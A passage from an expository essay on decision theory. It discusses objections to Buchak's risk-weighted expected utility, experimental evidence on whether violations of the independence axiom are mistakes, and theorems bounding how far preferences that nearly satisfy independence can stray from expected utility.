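In 2015 the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued that expected utility theory can accommodate Buchak's agents. He treats the same prize in two lotteries as two outcomes. To get each outcome's new utility, he divides its contribution to the lottery's risk-weighted value by its probability. The lottery's expected utility, calculated with these new values, equals its risk-weighted value. This method sets the utilities by a definite rule, unlike simply labelling every outcome with its lottery.

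In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that the new utilities do not correspond to anything the agent wants. In the gamble on $5 million, for example, $1 million gets a new utility of 1.09 and $5 million gets only 0.2. If we subtract 1 from all the original utilities, which changes none of the agent's preferences, $1 million gets 0 and $5 million gets 0.1, so the order is reversed. Since the order depends on an arbitrary choice of zero, we cannot use the new utilities to determine which outcome the agent prefers. The reply works, though it does not rule out a better redescription.

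Pettigrew also argues that the value an agent gives to an act should be a good estimate of the utility the act will produce. One bet on a coin toss might pay 100 units of utility on heads and nothing on tails, and a second bet on the same toss might pay 100 on tails and nothing on heads. An expected utility maximiser values each bet at 50, while an agent with the squared function values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0. The squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first agent and 6,250 for the second, so the second agent's estimates are always worse overall.

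Buchak answers that her agent's values rank acts as means to the agent's ends and are not estimates. An agent who cares more about bad results therefore need not treat all errors alike. She concedes that we can then no longer see the agent as aiming at accuracy in Pettigrew's sense. This seems a small loss, because a person who would sell a bet for $25 is not predicting that it will pay $25.

Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, raises the more serious problem that such agents may choose one plan when another available plan would turn out better in every case. Suppose the agent with the squared function must choose between the sure million and the gamble. Someone offers her $10 to hear first whether the winning ticket is among tickets 1 to 11. If it is, she will be choosing between a sure million and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. She values the second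 at 1.65, so she will take it. She foresees that listening will leave her with the gamble plus $10, so she declines the offer and takes the sure million. But if she had listened and then taken the million, she would have been $10 better off whichever ticket won.

Buchak's reply depends on what we take an agent to be. If an agent is a series of selves who each choose only for the present, no single self can choose the better plan. The selves are like two players in a game who each respond sensibly to the other but both do worse than they could have. The result is unfortunate, but nobody has acted irrationally. If the agent is one person who chooses a plan and carries it out, she can be resolute, take the $10 and keep the million. Buchak admits that we can't accept her theory together with both sophisticated choice and standards of rationality for the whole series of choices.

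The first reply means giving up the natural view that a person who predictably wastes $10 has made a mistake. The second requires the agent to keep the $1 million after learning that the ticket is between 1 and 11, even though by her own rule the chance of $5 million is worth considerably more. Her theory therefore has the same problems as resolute choice.

Briggs's other, practical objection is that Buchak's agents often cannot break a decision into parts and value each part separately, as expected utility maximisers can. In Briggs's example, a frozen yogurt may be cursed and may come with a free topping. Buchak shows that her agent can assess the cursed and uncursed cases separately, because every cursed case is worse than every uncursed one. The agent cannot do the same for the cases with and without a topping, because their values overlap. This makes decisions more difficult, but it hardly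 shows that the agent is irrational.

### Betweenness, and theories meant as descriptions

Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, weakens independence differently, using the betweenness axiom of the economist Chew Soo Hong. If an agent prefers one lottery to another, betweenness requires any mixture of the two to rank between them. If the lotteries are equally good, every mixture must be just as good. In the probability triangle, lines joining equally good lotteries must be straight but need not be parallel. Each line can have its own utility function, which leaves room for the Allais choices.

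Dekel calls betweenness normatively appealing, and part of its appeal is that it suits game theory. An equilibrium may require a player to randomise between two actions, and a player who finds the mixture worse than either action will not randomise. Buchak's cautious agents can have this preference. If the risk function squares probabilities and utility is proportional to money, a sure $25 and an even chance of $100 are both worth $25, but a fifty-fifty mixture of the two is worth only $18.75. This violates betweenness, so betweenness and Buchak's theory offer different defences of the Allais choices, and a person cannot simply adopt both.

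The difference affects how easily an outsider can exploit them. In Green's model, someone who starts with a sure amount can be exploited only if they sometimes prefer a mixture to both of its parts. Agents who satisfy betweenness never have this preference, and neither does Buchak's cautious agent, but her bold agent with r(p) = √p sometimes does. Anyone with the usual Allais preferences can still be exploited by a money pump that starts with a lottery.

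Most other rivals to expected utility have no such normative defence. As Thoma (2019) notes in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, most of their inventors offered them only as descriptions of behaviour. Prospect theory is the best-known example. When the probabilities are given, Buchak's formula is the same as the one in the rank-dependent theory that the economist John Quiggin published in 1982. Buchak gave the formula a normative interpretation and showed how to derive an agent's probabilities from their preferences.

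Dillenberger and Lu (2026), in *Pure Risk*, continue the descriptive tradition with a model in which people have different attitudes to risk in different areas of life. Their example is a traveller who finds a holiday in Rome as good as $3,000, New York as good as $2,950 and Barcelona as good as $2,800. The traveller goes by the average when gambling with money, so an even chance of $3,000 or $2,800 is worth $2,900. But the traveller tolerates more risk with cities, and so prefers an even chance of Rome or Barcelona to a certain trip to New York. The model keeps expected utility within each area and drops independence only where areas mix. The violations can still be large. On a scale where Barcelona is 0 and Rome is 1, an even chance of the two cities can be worth 0.84 in the model, while the matching gamble for money is worth 0.5.

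### Smooth preferences

Machina asked in 1982 how much of expected utility theory would survive if preferences were only smooth, meaning that a lottery's value changes without jumps or kinks as its probabilities change. Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, explains that a surprising amount does. Around any lottery, a smooth value function is approximately linear in the probabilities, so an agent ranks very small changes to that lottery almost exactly as an expected utility maximiser would. Machina calls the utilities that describe this ranking a local utility function.

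The value q² + s² from the Allais table is smooth, so a small change in the chances alters it by about 2q times the change in q plus 2s times the change in s. If we set the local utility of winning nothing to 0, the local utility of $1 million is therefore 2q, and that of $5 million is 2q + 2s.

Machina showed that we can draw conclusions about all lotteries from an agent's local utility functions. If all of these functions show diminishing returns to wealth, the agent dislikes any change that spreads outcomes further apart but keeps their average the same. Economists can therefore keep many standard results about insurance and investment without assuming independence.

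The agent can still be far from maximising expected utility overall, because its local utilities can differ greatly from one lottery to another. At the sure million, q is 1 and s is 0, so $1 million and $5 million both have a local utility of 2. At the 10 per cent chance of $5 million, their local utilities are 0.2 and 0.4, so the larger prize counts for twice as much. No single expected utility maximiser has both sets of utilities, so the agent resembles a different one at each lottery.

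Machina notes that the local ranking typically does not match the agent's real ranking exactly, even in a very small neighbourhood of a single lottery. Smoothness also does not limit the size of violations between lotteries that are far apart, such as the sure million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Someone adjusting an investment portfolio slightly can use the result to treat the adjustment as an ordinary expected utility problem, but they would need new utilities after a large change in their prospects.

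### The long run

People rarely face a gamble in isolation, and over a long series of gambles, agents who violate independence may come to choose much as expected utility maximisers do. Armstrong (2009) proves a result of this kind in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*. He fixes a utility function in advance and assumes that the agent never prefers a lottery to receiving its average for certain, but treats the lottery as almost as good as that average if its standard deviation is small enough compared with the average.

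Suppose the agent will face n independent gambles, each with an average gain of β and a standard deviation below K. Taking them all gives an average gain of nβ, with a standard deviation below K√n. As n grows, the standard deviation shrinks relative to the average, so the whole collection becomes almost as good as a certain gain of nβ. Refusing more than a small fraction of the gambles would give up more average gain than avoiding the remaining risk is worth. With enough gambles, the agent must therefore accept nearly all of them.

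Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach must also refuse the hundred. Buchak's theory allows both of the colleague's choices. With the squared function and utility proportional to money, a single bet is worth −$25. A hundred together are worth about $4,155, slightly more than the figure Thoma gives, and the chance of losing money on them is less than one in 2,000.

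Thoma turns this into an objection. If agents realise that each small bet is one of many, and choose resolutely, then Buchak's theory recommends approximately the same choices as expected utility theory, so it no longer justifies the caution about small bets that it was supposed to justify. Buchak could allow people to consider each bet separately, but then their choices would depend on how they happened to group the bets, and r would no longer describe a steady attitude to risk.

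Thoma's objection is strong for small, repeated bets, but it doesn't cover every case. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, points out that the agreement can fail when options have equal averages, when the stakes are unusually high, for some attitudes to risk, and near the end of a person's life. An agent with the squared function prefers a sure gain of 1 to an even chance of 2, however often the choice recurs. An agent who looks only at the worst possible outcome would refuse Samuelson's hundred bets, because the total loss could be $10,000. And an agent with the squared function refuses when only two bets remain, unless bets already settled still count.

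The gambles also have to be independent. If a single coin toss settles all hundred of Samuelson's bets, they amount to an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000. The agent with the squared function values this at −$2,500 and so refuses it.

Even when the argument works, it may require a very long series of choices. Wilkinson describes a donor who can pay for surgery that will certainly cure one person of blindness, or support lobbying with a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing blindness in 101 people. On average, the lobbying helps 0.01 more people. Under the squared function, the total from a long series is worth roughly its average less 0.56 standard deviations. The donor would have to make this choice about 320,000 times before the lobbying was worth more than the surgery.

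Allais's choices are even further from the conditions of the theorem, because few people will ever be offered a sure million, let alone repeatedly. A lifetime of small bets worth a few thousand dollars would barely change the risk in choosing between that million and the gamble, so an agent who accepts all of Samuelson's bets can still have the usual Allais preferences.

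## What people choose and what they endorse on reflection

Buchak's theory permits the usual Allais choices, but some people who make them do not endorse them on reflection. Savage, for example, made these choices and then corrected them. Gilboa's test counts a violation of the axiom as irrational only for people who would also correct their choices once they understood the violation. Economists and psychologists have run versions of this test since the late 1960s and still disagree about the result.

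The test can show whether independence is a standard people already hold themselves to. If nearly everyone who violated the axiom changed their choices once they understood it, an adviser who helped people satisfy it would be giving them what they wanted. But the test can't show that they are right to want it. It also can't distinguish a person who understands the axiom and rejects it from one who never followed the explanation, since both keep their choices. The outcome may also depend on who explains the axiom, since someone who gives up the Allais choices after hearing Savage's argument might have kept them after hearing Allais's.

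### Adopting the axiom in advance

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people problems like those of Allais and Ellsberg, showed them arguments about their choices and let them choose again. Few changed their minds. The sample was small and no money was at stake, but for decades most economists took such results to mean that people who violate the axiom prefer to violate it.

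Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They worried that people might revise a choice out of embarrassment when an expert tells them they have broken a rule, so they let people pick the rules first. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw each rule as a picture in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. The picture for independence showed that if the participant chose black over grey, the computer would choose a mixture of black and white over the same mixture of grey and white. Participants decided whether to let the rule make such choices for them or to choose for themselves.

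They then made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had selected to tempt them into violations. Finally, they saw every conflict between a rule they had adopted and their lottery choices. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. One randomly selected decision determined what each person earned.

Nielsen and Rehbeck tested six axioms, including independence and a close relative, branch independence. Branch independence requires that if two mixtures share a part, replacing that part in both with the same alternative should not change which mixture a person prefers. Allais's four lotteries form two choices related in this way.

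On average, about 85 per cent of participants adopted an axiom; 83 per cent adopted independence and 82 per cent adopted branch independence. To check that people weren't simply agreeing with whatever appeared on the screen, the researchers also offered the opposite of each axiom. Under the opposite of independence, for example, a person who had rejected a lottery would choose the mixture containing it. Only about 10 per cent adopted the opposites, although 14 per cent adopted the opposite of independence and 15 per cent adopted the opposite of branch independence.

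Adopting an axiom did not help people obey it. Three quarters of those who adopted independence violated it at least once in three questions. The table shows what people did when they saw the conflict:

| Rule adopted and violated | Violations | Left both unchanged | Dropped the rule | Changed lotteries to fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
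| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Independence (online study) | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence (online study) | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

In the remaining few cases, people changed something but were still inconsistent, or changed both the rule and the lotteries.

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude from the first row that violations are often mistakes. But independence did worse than average. People changed their lottery choices to satisfy it in only a third of cases, compared with 78 per cent for an axiom that requires someone who picks a lottery from a set of three to pick it again when the set is cut to two. The figure for branch independence is better, but it comes from 22 people answering one question. Neither version of that question offered a sure prize, so it didn't test the reason people usually give for the Allais choices.

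A better test is a question modelled on Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem. Participants chose between $10 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $13.50, and then between a 25 per cent chance of $10 and a 20 per cent chance of $13.50. Thirty-seven people had adopted the independence axiom but violated it in these choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 11 of them changed their choices to fit the axiom, 4 dropped the axiom and 21 left the conflict unresolved.

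Gilboa's test gives no clear result for those 21 people, who neither corrected the violation nor rejected the axiom. They may have been tired. Participants left 31 per cent of conflicts unresolved the first time an axiom came up and 40 per cent the last time, though a difference of that size could be chance. They may also have accepted the rule in general while making an exception to it, a possibility Gilboa and colleagues had raised, and that would be a kind of near-satisfaction. But participants were instructed not to adopt a rule if it would sometimes fail to give them their favourite option, so anyone who wanted exceptions had good reason to decline the rule.

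Nielsen and Rehbeck charged another group $1 for making their own choices, so that adopting a rule made sense even for someone who thought it only mostly right. More people in this group adopted the axioms, and they tolerated more conflicts between the axioms and their choices. Of 100 violations of independence, they left 59 unchanged and dropped the axiom in only 5 cases. They seem to have treated independence as a good rule that allowed exceptions.

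The online study of 500 people makes it harder to interpret revisions as corrected mistakes. Three quarters adopted independence and a quarter adopted its opposite. When their choices conflicted with the rule they had adopted, they revised their lottery choices to fit the opposite of independence exactly as often as to fit independence. Some of those who adopted the opposite were probably not paying attention. Still, a general tendency to follow any rule one has adopted would produce the same figures.

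Participants who scored above average on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures how well people resist an obvious but wrong answer, sided with the independence axiom less often than those who scored below average. The higher scorers changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 27 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 30 per cent. The lower scorers changed their choices in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 17 per cent. If violations were mistakes that careful people notice, one would expect the higher scorers to side with the axiom more often.

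In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data, giving each axiom equal weight where they could and allowing for each person having made many choices. People clearly preferred every axiom to its opposite. But they were significantly more likely to correct violations of an axiom than violations of its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and the one about sets of three lotteries. There was no significant difference for independence. The laboratory data contain only 29 violations of the opposite of independence, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected, but the much larger online study found none either.

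Bayle and colleagues suspect that violations involving mixtures are harder to recognise, even with an explanation on the screen. If so, a person who leaves a violation of independence uncorrected may have failed to recognise it rather than rejected the axiom.

### Arguments on both sides

In 2024 the economists Humphrey and Kruse repeated Slovic and Tversky's experiment with 147 people and real money. Participants who had violated the sure-thing principle in an Allais-type problem read an argument for obeying it, while those who had obeyed it read an argument for Allais's choices. Then everyone chose again.

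Both arguments persuaded some people. After the arguments, 32 of the 60 people who had violated the principle obeyed it, and 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it violated it, so the rate of violation stayed at about 41 per cent. Violations had previously gone in both directions about equally often, but now 50 of the 61 violators made the choices that Allais defended.

Explaining the principle removed many violations that had no obvious rationale, such as gambling when a safe prize was available and then playing safe when it was not. Explaining Allais's view led to new violations that did have a rationale. By Gilboa's test, the 33 people who stopped obeying the principle had been mistaken to obey it. Either pattern of choice can therefore be a mistake under this test, depending on which argument a person has heard. A second study by Humphrey and Kruse, in 2025, also found that people often stand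 by their violations.

### Why the experiments disagree

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design to test how much the result depends on it. They recruited 237 people in Bonn, mostly undergraduates, for the main experiment and tested four axioms, including branch independence but not independence itself.

One change was to leave out the opposites and the meaningless rules that Nielsen and Rehbeck had mixed in with the axioms. Critics had suggested that sensible rules look more attractive beside silly ones. Without the silly ones, an average of 61 per cent of participants adopted an axiom, and only 40 per cent adopted branch independence. That is a large fall from 82 per cent, but the researchers also described the rules more precisely and called them "choice assistants", so the omission may not explain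 all of it.

Herweg and colleagues also changed how participants saw the lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck had listed the prizes and their chances, but Herweg and colleagues tied each prize to a range of numbers from 1 to 100, much like Savage's tickets, so that people could see what the other lottery would have paid on the same number. They expected this to make regret more salient and to give people a reason to violate the axioms. But when they showed plain lists to another 112 people, the violations that remained were just as deliberate. The numbered display also didn't affect most people the way Savage's table had affected him. About 40 per cent violated branch independence with it, compared with 47 per cent with the plain lists.

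The most important change was in who could revise. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had adopted an axiom and then violated it. In Bonn, everyone reviewed all their choices relating to an axiom together, whether or not they had adopted it. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the axiom, and as intentional if the person kept violating the axiom and ended up declining it.

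Herweg and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of the violations they could classify were intentional, and 91 per cent for branch independence. When they excluded people who had not adopted the axiom at the start, the figure for branch independence fell to 62.5 per cent, and those for the other three axioms fell by about as much. Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore comes from whom each study counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked whether people who accept an axiom regret violating it, while Herweg and colleagues also asked whether people accept it in the first place. Gilboa's test applies to everyone who violates the axiom, so the broader group is the right one to use.

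However, the classification in Bonn probably exaggerates how many people reject the axioms. A person may agree with a rule but decline to adopt it because, as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, people generally dislike handing decisions over, and someone who expects to follow the rule anyway gains little by adopting it. If such a person then violates the axiom and is too tired to change anything, Herweg and colleagues count the violation as intentional. In about 70 per cent of the intentional cases, the person had declined the axiom at the start and never changed their mind. In the other 30 per cent, the person had adopted the axiom and dropped it after seeing their choices, which is much stronger evidence of rejection.

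Herweg and colleagues also classified the participants. Of those they could classify, about 24 per cent never violated an axiom, 24 per cent corrected every violation and 52 per cent intentionally violated at least one of the four axioms. But they could classify fewer than half of the participants, so the intentional violators make up only 23 per cent of all participants. For branch independence alone, about 24 per cent of all participants violated the axiom intentionally, and fewer than 3 per cent did so by mistake.

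### Independence in six steps

A person who rejects independence might object to only one part of the reasoning behind it. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) divided the axiom into six simpler ones and tested each separately. They asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement. In one version, a student whose imagined investments had done badly by age 50 could choose between $72,000 a year for certain and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

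The students faced choices like this in several settings. At first the choice stood alone. In another setting it appeared on a tree of possible investments, with the branches that could have happened but had not greyed out. In another it was part of a plan the student had to make in advance, at the age of 35. Finally, the students compared whole plans, first as lotteries with several stages and then as lotteries with one. Under each of the six axioms, moving from one setting to the next should make no difference to the choice. Together with transitivity, completeness and continuity, the six axioms imply expected utility.

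When two of a student's answers conflicted, the researchers asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices, and let the student change either answer or both. To hide what they were looking for, they asked the same question about many pairs of answers that agreed. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46 per cent of the conflicting pairs and only 1.9 per cent of the pairs that agreed. The share of possible conflicts that occurred fell from 22.4 per cent at the start to 8.4 per cent at the end of the second session.

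One of the axioms used to derive expected utility requires people to treat a lottery with several stages as equivalent to its single-stage version. In one pair of questions that differed only in the number of stages, 26 per cent of the returning students initially gave conflicting answers. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that violations of this axiom, and of four of the other five, are mostly mistakes.

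The exception is the axiom linking a choice shown alone to the same choice shown beside greyed-out branches. Conflicts over this axiom did not decline in either session. Benjamin and colleagues connect them with regret, or with a habit of judging an outcome against what might have been.

This step is very close to separability, a premise of Gustafsson's money pumps. Machina rejects that premise because past risks may still matter. The students seem to have resisted the argument for expected utility at the same point as the philosophers and economists who dispute it. But they were making imaginary choices about a distant retirement, and leaving an answer unchanged does not show that they shared Machina's reasons.

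### Preferences and random error

None of these experiments measured how large the violations were. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore avoided comparing axioms, since violating one may matter more to a person than violating another. Many violations could also be random slips by people who were almost indifferent.

Random error can even create the appearance of a systematic violation. Suppose everyone in a group maximises expected utility and has the same mild preference for a sure $3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. They judge the options with some error, so only 80 per cent choose the $3,000. Dividing both chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, but the errors stay the same size. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent will then choose the 25 per cent chance of $3,000 over the 20 per cent chance of $4,000.

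If the errors in the two choices are independent, a third of the group will take the sure $3,000 and then the 20 per cent chance of $4,000, which is the usual common-ratio pattern, and only 12 per cent will show the reverse. An experimenter might conclude that people systematically violate independence, although nobody in the group has preferences that violate it. Such errors cannot explain everything, since the majority of this group favours the $3,000 option in each choice, whereas the majority in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment switched from the $3,000 option to the $4,000 option.

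McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, avoided the problem by asking for valuations. For example, one can ask a person what sum for certain would be as good as an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, and then what sum would make a 25 per cent chance of winning it as good as a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. Expected utility theory requires the same answer to both questions. Errors will push some answers up and others down, but under common assumptions they do not, on average, raise the answers to one question relative to the other.

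In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference. Participants were therefore near expected utility in the sense that they had no shared bias away from it in these problems, but individuals may still have been far from it. If half of them had valued the second lottery $500 too high and the other half $500 too low, the average would have been the same.

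The result may not hold for other prizes and probabilities. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), the same researchers studied common-ratio problems together with problems like Allais's four lotteries, and varied the numbers much more widely. They found regular patterns that the leading alternatives to expected utility do not fit, and proposed a new model based on what they call upside potential. If behaviour varies this much with the prizes and probabilities, a person's distance from expected utility will depend on which problems the experimenter chooses.

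### Distance in perception and in money

Economists often measure how far people depart from expected utility by asking them to divide a budget among assets that pay out in different events. In 2023 Federico Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Kota Saito proposed an index for such experiments. It is the smallest error in a person's perception of prices, beliefs or utilities that would reconcile all their choices with expected utility. A score of 0.1, for example, means the choices are consistent with someone who maximises expected utility but misjudges relative prices by up to about 10 per cent.

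Applying the index to three large experiments revealed many people whose choices fitted some utility function but not expected utility. A person can therefore be perfectly consistent in the ordinary sense and still be some distance from satisfying independence.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance in money instead. It uses data from an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three accounts 50 times, at changing prices. Only one account would pay out. As with Ellsberg's urn, one account had a known one-third chance, while the other two shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportions.

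Their measure goes back to the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose someone with $100 to spend buys bundle A when bundle B would have cost $95, and later spends $100 on B when A would have cost $95. Each bundle seems better than the other, which is a contradiction. The contradiction disappears if we treat the person as having only $95 each time, because we then no longer assume that they preferred the bundle they bought to one that cost $5 less. The person's score is 0.95, and we can say that they wasted up to 5 per cent of their budget through inconsistency. Researchers can calculate similar scores for stricter theories, including expected utility, by finding how far the budgets must shrink before the theory fits.

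Nobody in the experiment satisfied expected utility exactly, and only 20 people fitted any increasing utility function exactly. With 50 choices at finely varying prices, an exact standard excludes almost everyone. Dembo and colleagues therefore compare how many people come close to each theory:

| What the choices must fit | People scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| A utility function that respects the known chances and treats the two uncertain accounts alike | 68.2% |
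| One that also treats all three accounts as equally likely | 44.8% |
| Expected utility with three equally likely accounts | 28.6% |

If a waste of up to 10 per cent counts as near, fewer than three in ten people come near to maximising expected utility. The drop between the first two rows comes from people who treat unknown odds differently from known ones, as in Ellsberg's problem. The drop to the last row comes from people who treat the accounts as equally likely but still do not maximise expected utility.

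The violations look small by a more generous standard. Dembo and colleagues matched each person with whichever of two alternatives to expected utility fitted their choices better. One alternative used the second row's conditions, and the other was a model of caution about unknown odds with one extra parameter. This raised people's scores by 0.038 on average, or slightly less than 4 per cent of the budget. For more than a quarter of the participants, the increase was over 5 per cent.

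An earlier experiment by the same researchers was identical except that participants knew all three chances were one third. Their scores for consistency with expected utility were very similar to those in the experiment with unknown odds. For most people, dropping independence while keeping transitivity and a preference for better chances improved the theory's fit only modestly. Failures of those two more basic requirements were much larger than the additional failures due to independence.

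For example, a person might buy 30 tokens in an expensive account and 10 in a cheap one when both are equally likely to pay out. Swapping the amounts would have given them the same chances of the same prizes for less money. No theory that permits the Allais choices on principle would justify this purchase, because it has nothing to do with certainty or regret. So when the odds are known, most people are close to satisfying independence, in the sense that violating it adds little to the money they already waste in other ways.

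These experiments used random budgets, whereas Allais designed his lotteries to expose a conflict with independence. Someone who wastes very little over 50 random budgets may still choose the sure million in Allais's first problem and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million in his second.

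## Theorems on preferences that almost satisfy the axiom

An experimenter can measure how far someone's choices are from expected utility, but only for the lotteries or budgets on offer. In a paper revised in January 2026, Chambers and Echenique instead consider an agent who ranks all lotteries and never violates a version of independence by more than a stated amount. They prove that the agent's utility must be close to an expected utility.

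Anderson (1986) proved in *"Almost" implies "near"* that, for a wide class of mathematical properties, anything that almost has the property is near something that has it exactly. For instance, two matrices that almost commute are near two that commute exactly. But the general principle doesn't give the distance, which is what matters for independence.

### Two relaxed axioms

In the earlier raffle, the best prize was a week's holiday and the worst was nothing. The utility u of a ticket is the chance of winning the holiday that the agent finds as good as having the ticket, which was 0.7 for the bicycle and 0.2 for the book. To use this scale, Chambers and Echenique assume that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. They also assume that the best and worst lotteries are sure prizes, and that a higher chance of the best prize is always better.

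Expected utility theory gives an even chance of the bicycle or the book a utility of 0.45. The first relaxed axiom, ε-reduction of compound lotteries, lets the agent miss this figure by less than ε. If ε is 0.02, the mixture can be worth anything between 0.43 and 0.47. In symbols, let b be the best prize and w the worst, and write ∼ for "exactly as good as". If A ∼ bαw, B ∼ bβw and ApB ∼ bγw, then

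|γ − (pα + (1 − p)β)| < ε.

The second relaxed axiom, ε-independence, adjusts the mixing probability. If A ∼ B, then for every C and every p there must be a probability q such that

|p − q| < ε and ApC ∼ BqC.

If q always equals p, this is the ordinary axiom for indifference.

Suppose there are d + 1 prizes. Theorem 1 says that if the agent satisfies ε-reduction, there is an affine utility ℓ, meaning one that is linear in the probabilities, such that

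|u(A) − ℓ(A)| < dε for every lottery A.

Theorem 2 gives a weaker bound, (d + 1)²ε, for an agent who satisfies ε-independence. In both theorems, ℓ equals u on every sure prize and assigns any other lottery the average utility of its prizes.

Theorem 1 also has a partial converse. If u and ℓ always differ by less than ε, the agent satisfies 4ε-reduction. If u is also the equivalent chance of the best prize, the agent satisfies 2ε-reduction, because the utility of the mixture and the average utility of its two parts are each off by less than ε.

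The distance between the two utilities is meaningful only if they share a scale. Cubing u leaves the agent's ranking unchanged but moves the utility of an even chance of the holiday from 0.5 to 0.125. An agent who satisfied independence exactly could then appear to violate it by 0.375. Dividing every utility by a thousand would make any violation look small. Chambers and Echenique avoid both problems by making the two utilities run from 0 to 1 and agree on the sure prizes.

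### Building a lottery one prize at a time

The proof of Theorem 1 builds each lottery from its prizes and counts the errors. Take the raffle ticket with a 0.5 chance of the bicycle, a 0.3 chance of the book and a 0.2 chance of nothing, which an expected utility maximiser values at 0.41. Let ε be 0.02.

1. Combine the book and nothing. Within their half of the ticket the book has a 0.6 chance, so the average utility is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. By ε-reduction, the agent's utility for this part is between 0.10 and 0.14.
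2. Mix this part equally with the bicycle. The average is now between 0.40 and 0.42, and ε-reduction allows a further error of 0.02, so the ticket is worth between 0.38 and 0.44.

The first error shrinks from 0.02 to 0.01 because that part makes up only half of the ticket. The bound in the proof omits this reduction and includes a full ε for each prize after the first. A lottery with k possible prizes therefore has an error below (k − 1)ε, and no lottery has more than d + 1 prizes. A ticket with two possible prizes has an error below ε, however many prizes the raffle has.

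Theorem 2 has a similar proof, but it replaces each prize with an equally good chance of the best prize. Each replacement can shift all the probabilities in the lottery by up to ε, so the errors accumulate faster.

### How near is near?

When ε is 0.02 and there are three prizes, the bound is 0.04 in Theorem 1 and 0.18 in Theorem 2. With eleven prizes, the bounds are 0.20 and 2.42. The bound of 2.42 is uninformative, because two utilities between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1.

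We can improve the bound for ε-independence by applying the axiom twice. In a mixture of A and B, we first replace A with the equally good chance of the best prize, then do the same with B. Each replacement shifts the mixing probability by less than ε, so the utility of the mixture changes by less than 2ε. The agent therefore satisfies 2ε-reduction, and Theorem 1 gives a bound of 2dε, which is 0.08 for three prizes and 0.40 for eleven.

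Taking account of the shrinking errors improves the bound even more. In *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and the Best Constants*, Dilworth, Howard and Roberts (2018) studied functions whose value at a mixture exceeds the average of the values at its two parts by at most a fixed amount. They calculated how large such a function can be if it is zero at every corner, that is, at every sure prize. Both u − ℓ and ℓ − u are functions of this kind, so their results reduce the bound in Theorem 1 from 2ε to about 1.67ε for three prizes, and from 10ε to about 3.55ε for eleven.

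A lottery with eight equally likely prizes shows why the improvement is so large. Adding the prizes one at a time takes seven steps. We can instead combine them in three rounds, first into four pairs, then into two groups of four, and then into the whole lottery. Each round adds less than ε to the total error, so the bound is 3ε rather than 7ε.

| Axiom and method, with ε = 0.02 | Three prizes | Eleven prizes |
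|---|---|---|
| ε-reduction, Theorem 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| ε-reduction, with the constants of Dilworth and colleagues | 0.033 | 0.071 |
| ε-independence, Theorem 2 | 0.18 | 2.42 |
| ε-independence applied twice, then Theorem 1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| ε-independence applied twice, then the same constants | 0.067 | 0.142 |

The bound now grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of prizes. With a hundred prizes and ε-reduction it is 0.13, whereas Theorem 1 gives 1.98. So a small violation limits the distance from expected utility even when there are many prizes, which the original bounds did not show.

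### An axiom that is less relaxed than it looks

In the definition of ε-independence, C can be any lottery, including B. Mixing B with itself gives B whatever the probability, so when C is B, adjusting q has no effect, and the axiom requires ApB to be exactly as good as B. However large ε is, then, a mixture of two equally good lotteries must be exactly as good as either of them. In the probability triangle, this means the lines joining equally good lotteries must be straight, though their slopes may vary.

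ε-independence therefore relaxes the axiom in one respect and not at all in another. It suits the agents that Dekel described, who satisfy betweenness. It excludes Buchak's cautious agent, who can find a mixture of two equally good lotteries worse than either. It also excludes the mother with one treat, even if she would give up almost nothing to toss the coin. ε-reduction treats these agents more leniently, since it allows a mixture to be slightly better or worse than both of its parts.

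Theorem 2 has no converse, a question Chambers and Echenique leave open. An agent can be near expected utility without almost satisfying the independence axiom. One example is an agent with r(p) = p^1.1 in Buchak's formula and utility proportional to money, who is never more than about 0.035 from expected utility. This agent values a sure $46.65 and an even chance of $100 equally, but values a fifty-fifty mixture of them at about $45.61, and so violates ε-independence for every ε. An exponent closer to 1 brings the agent as near to expected utility as we like, but the violation remains.

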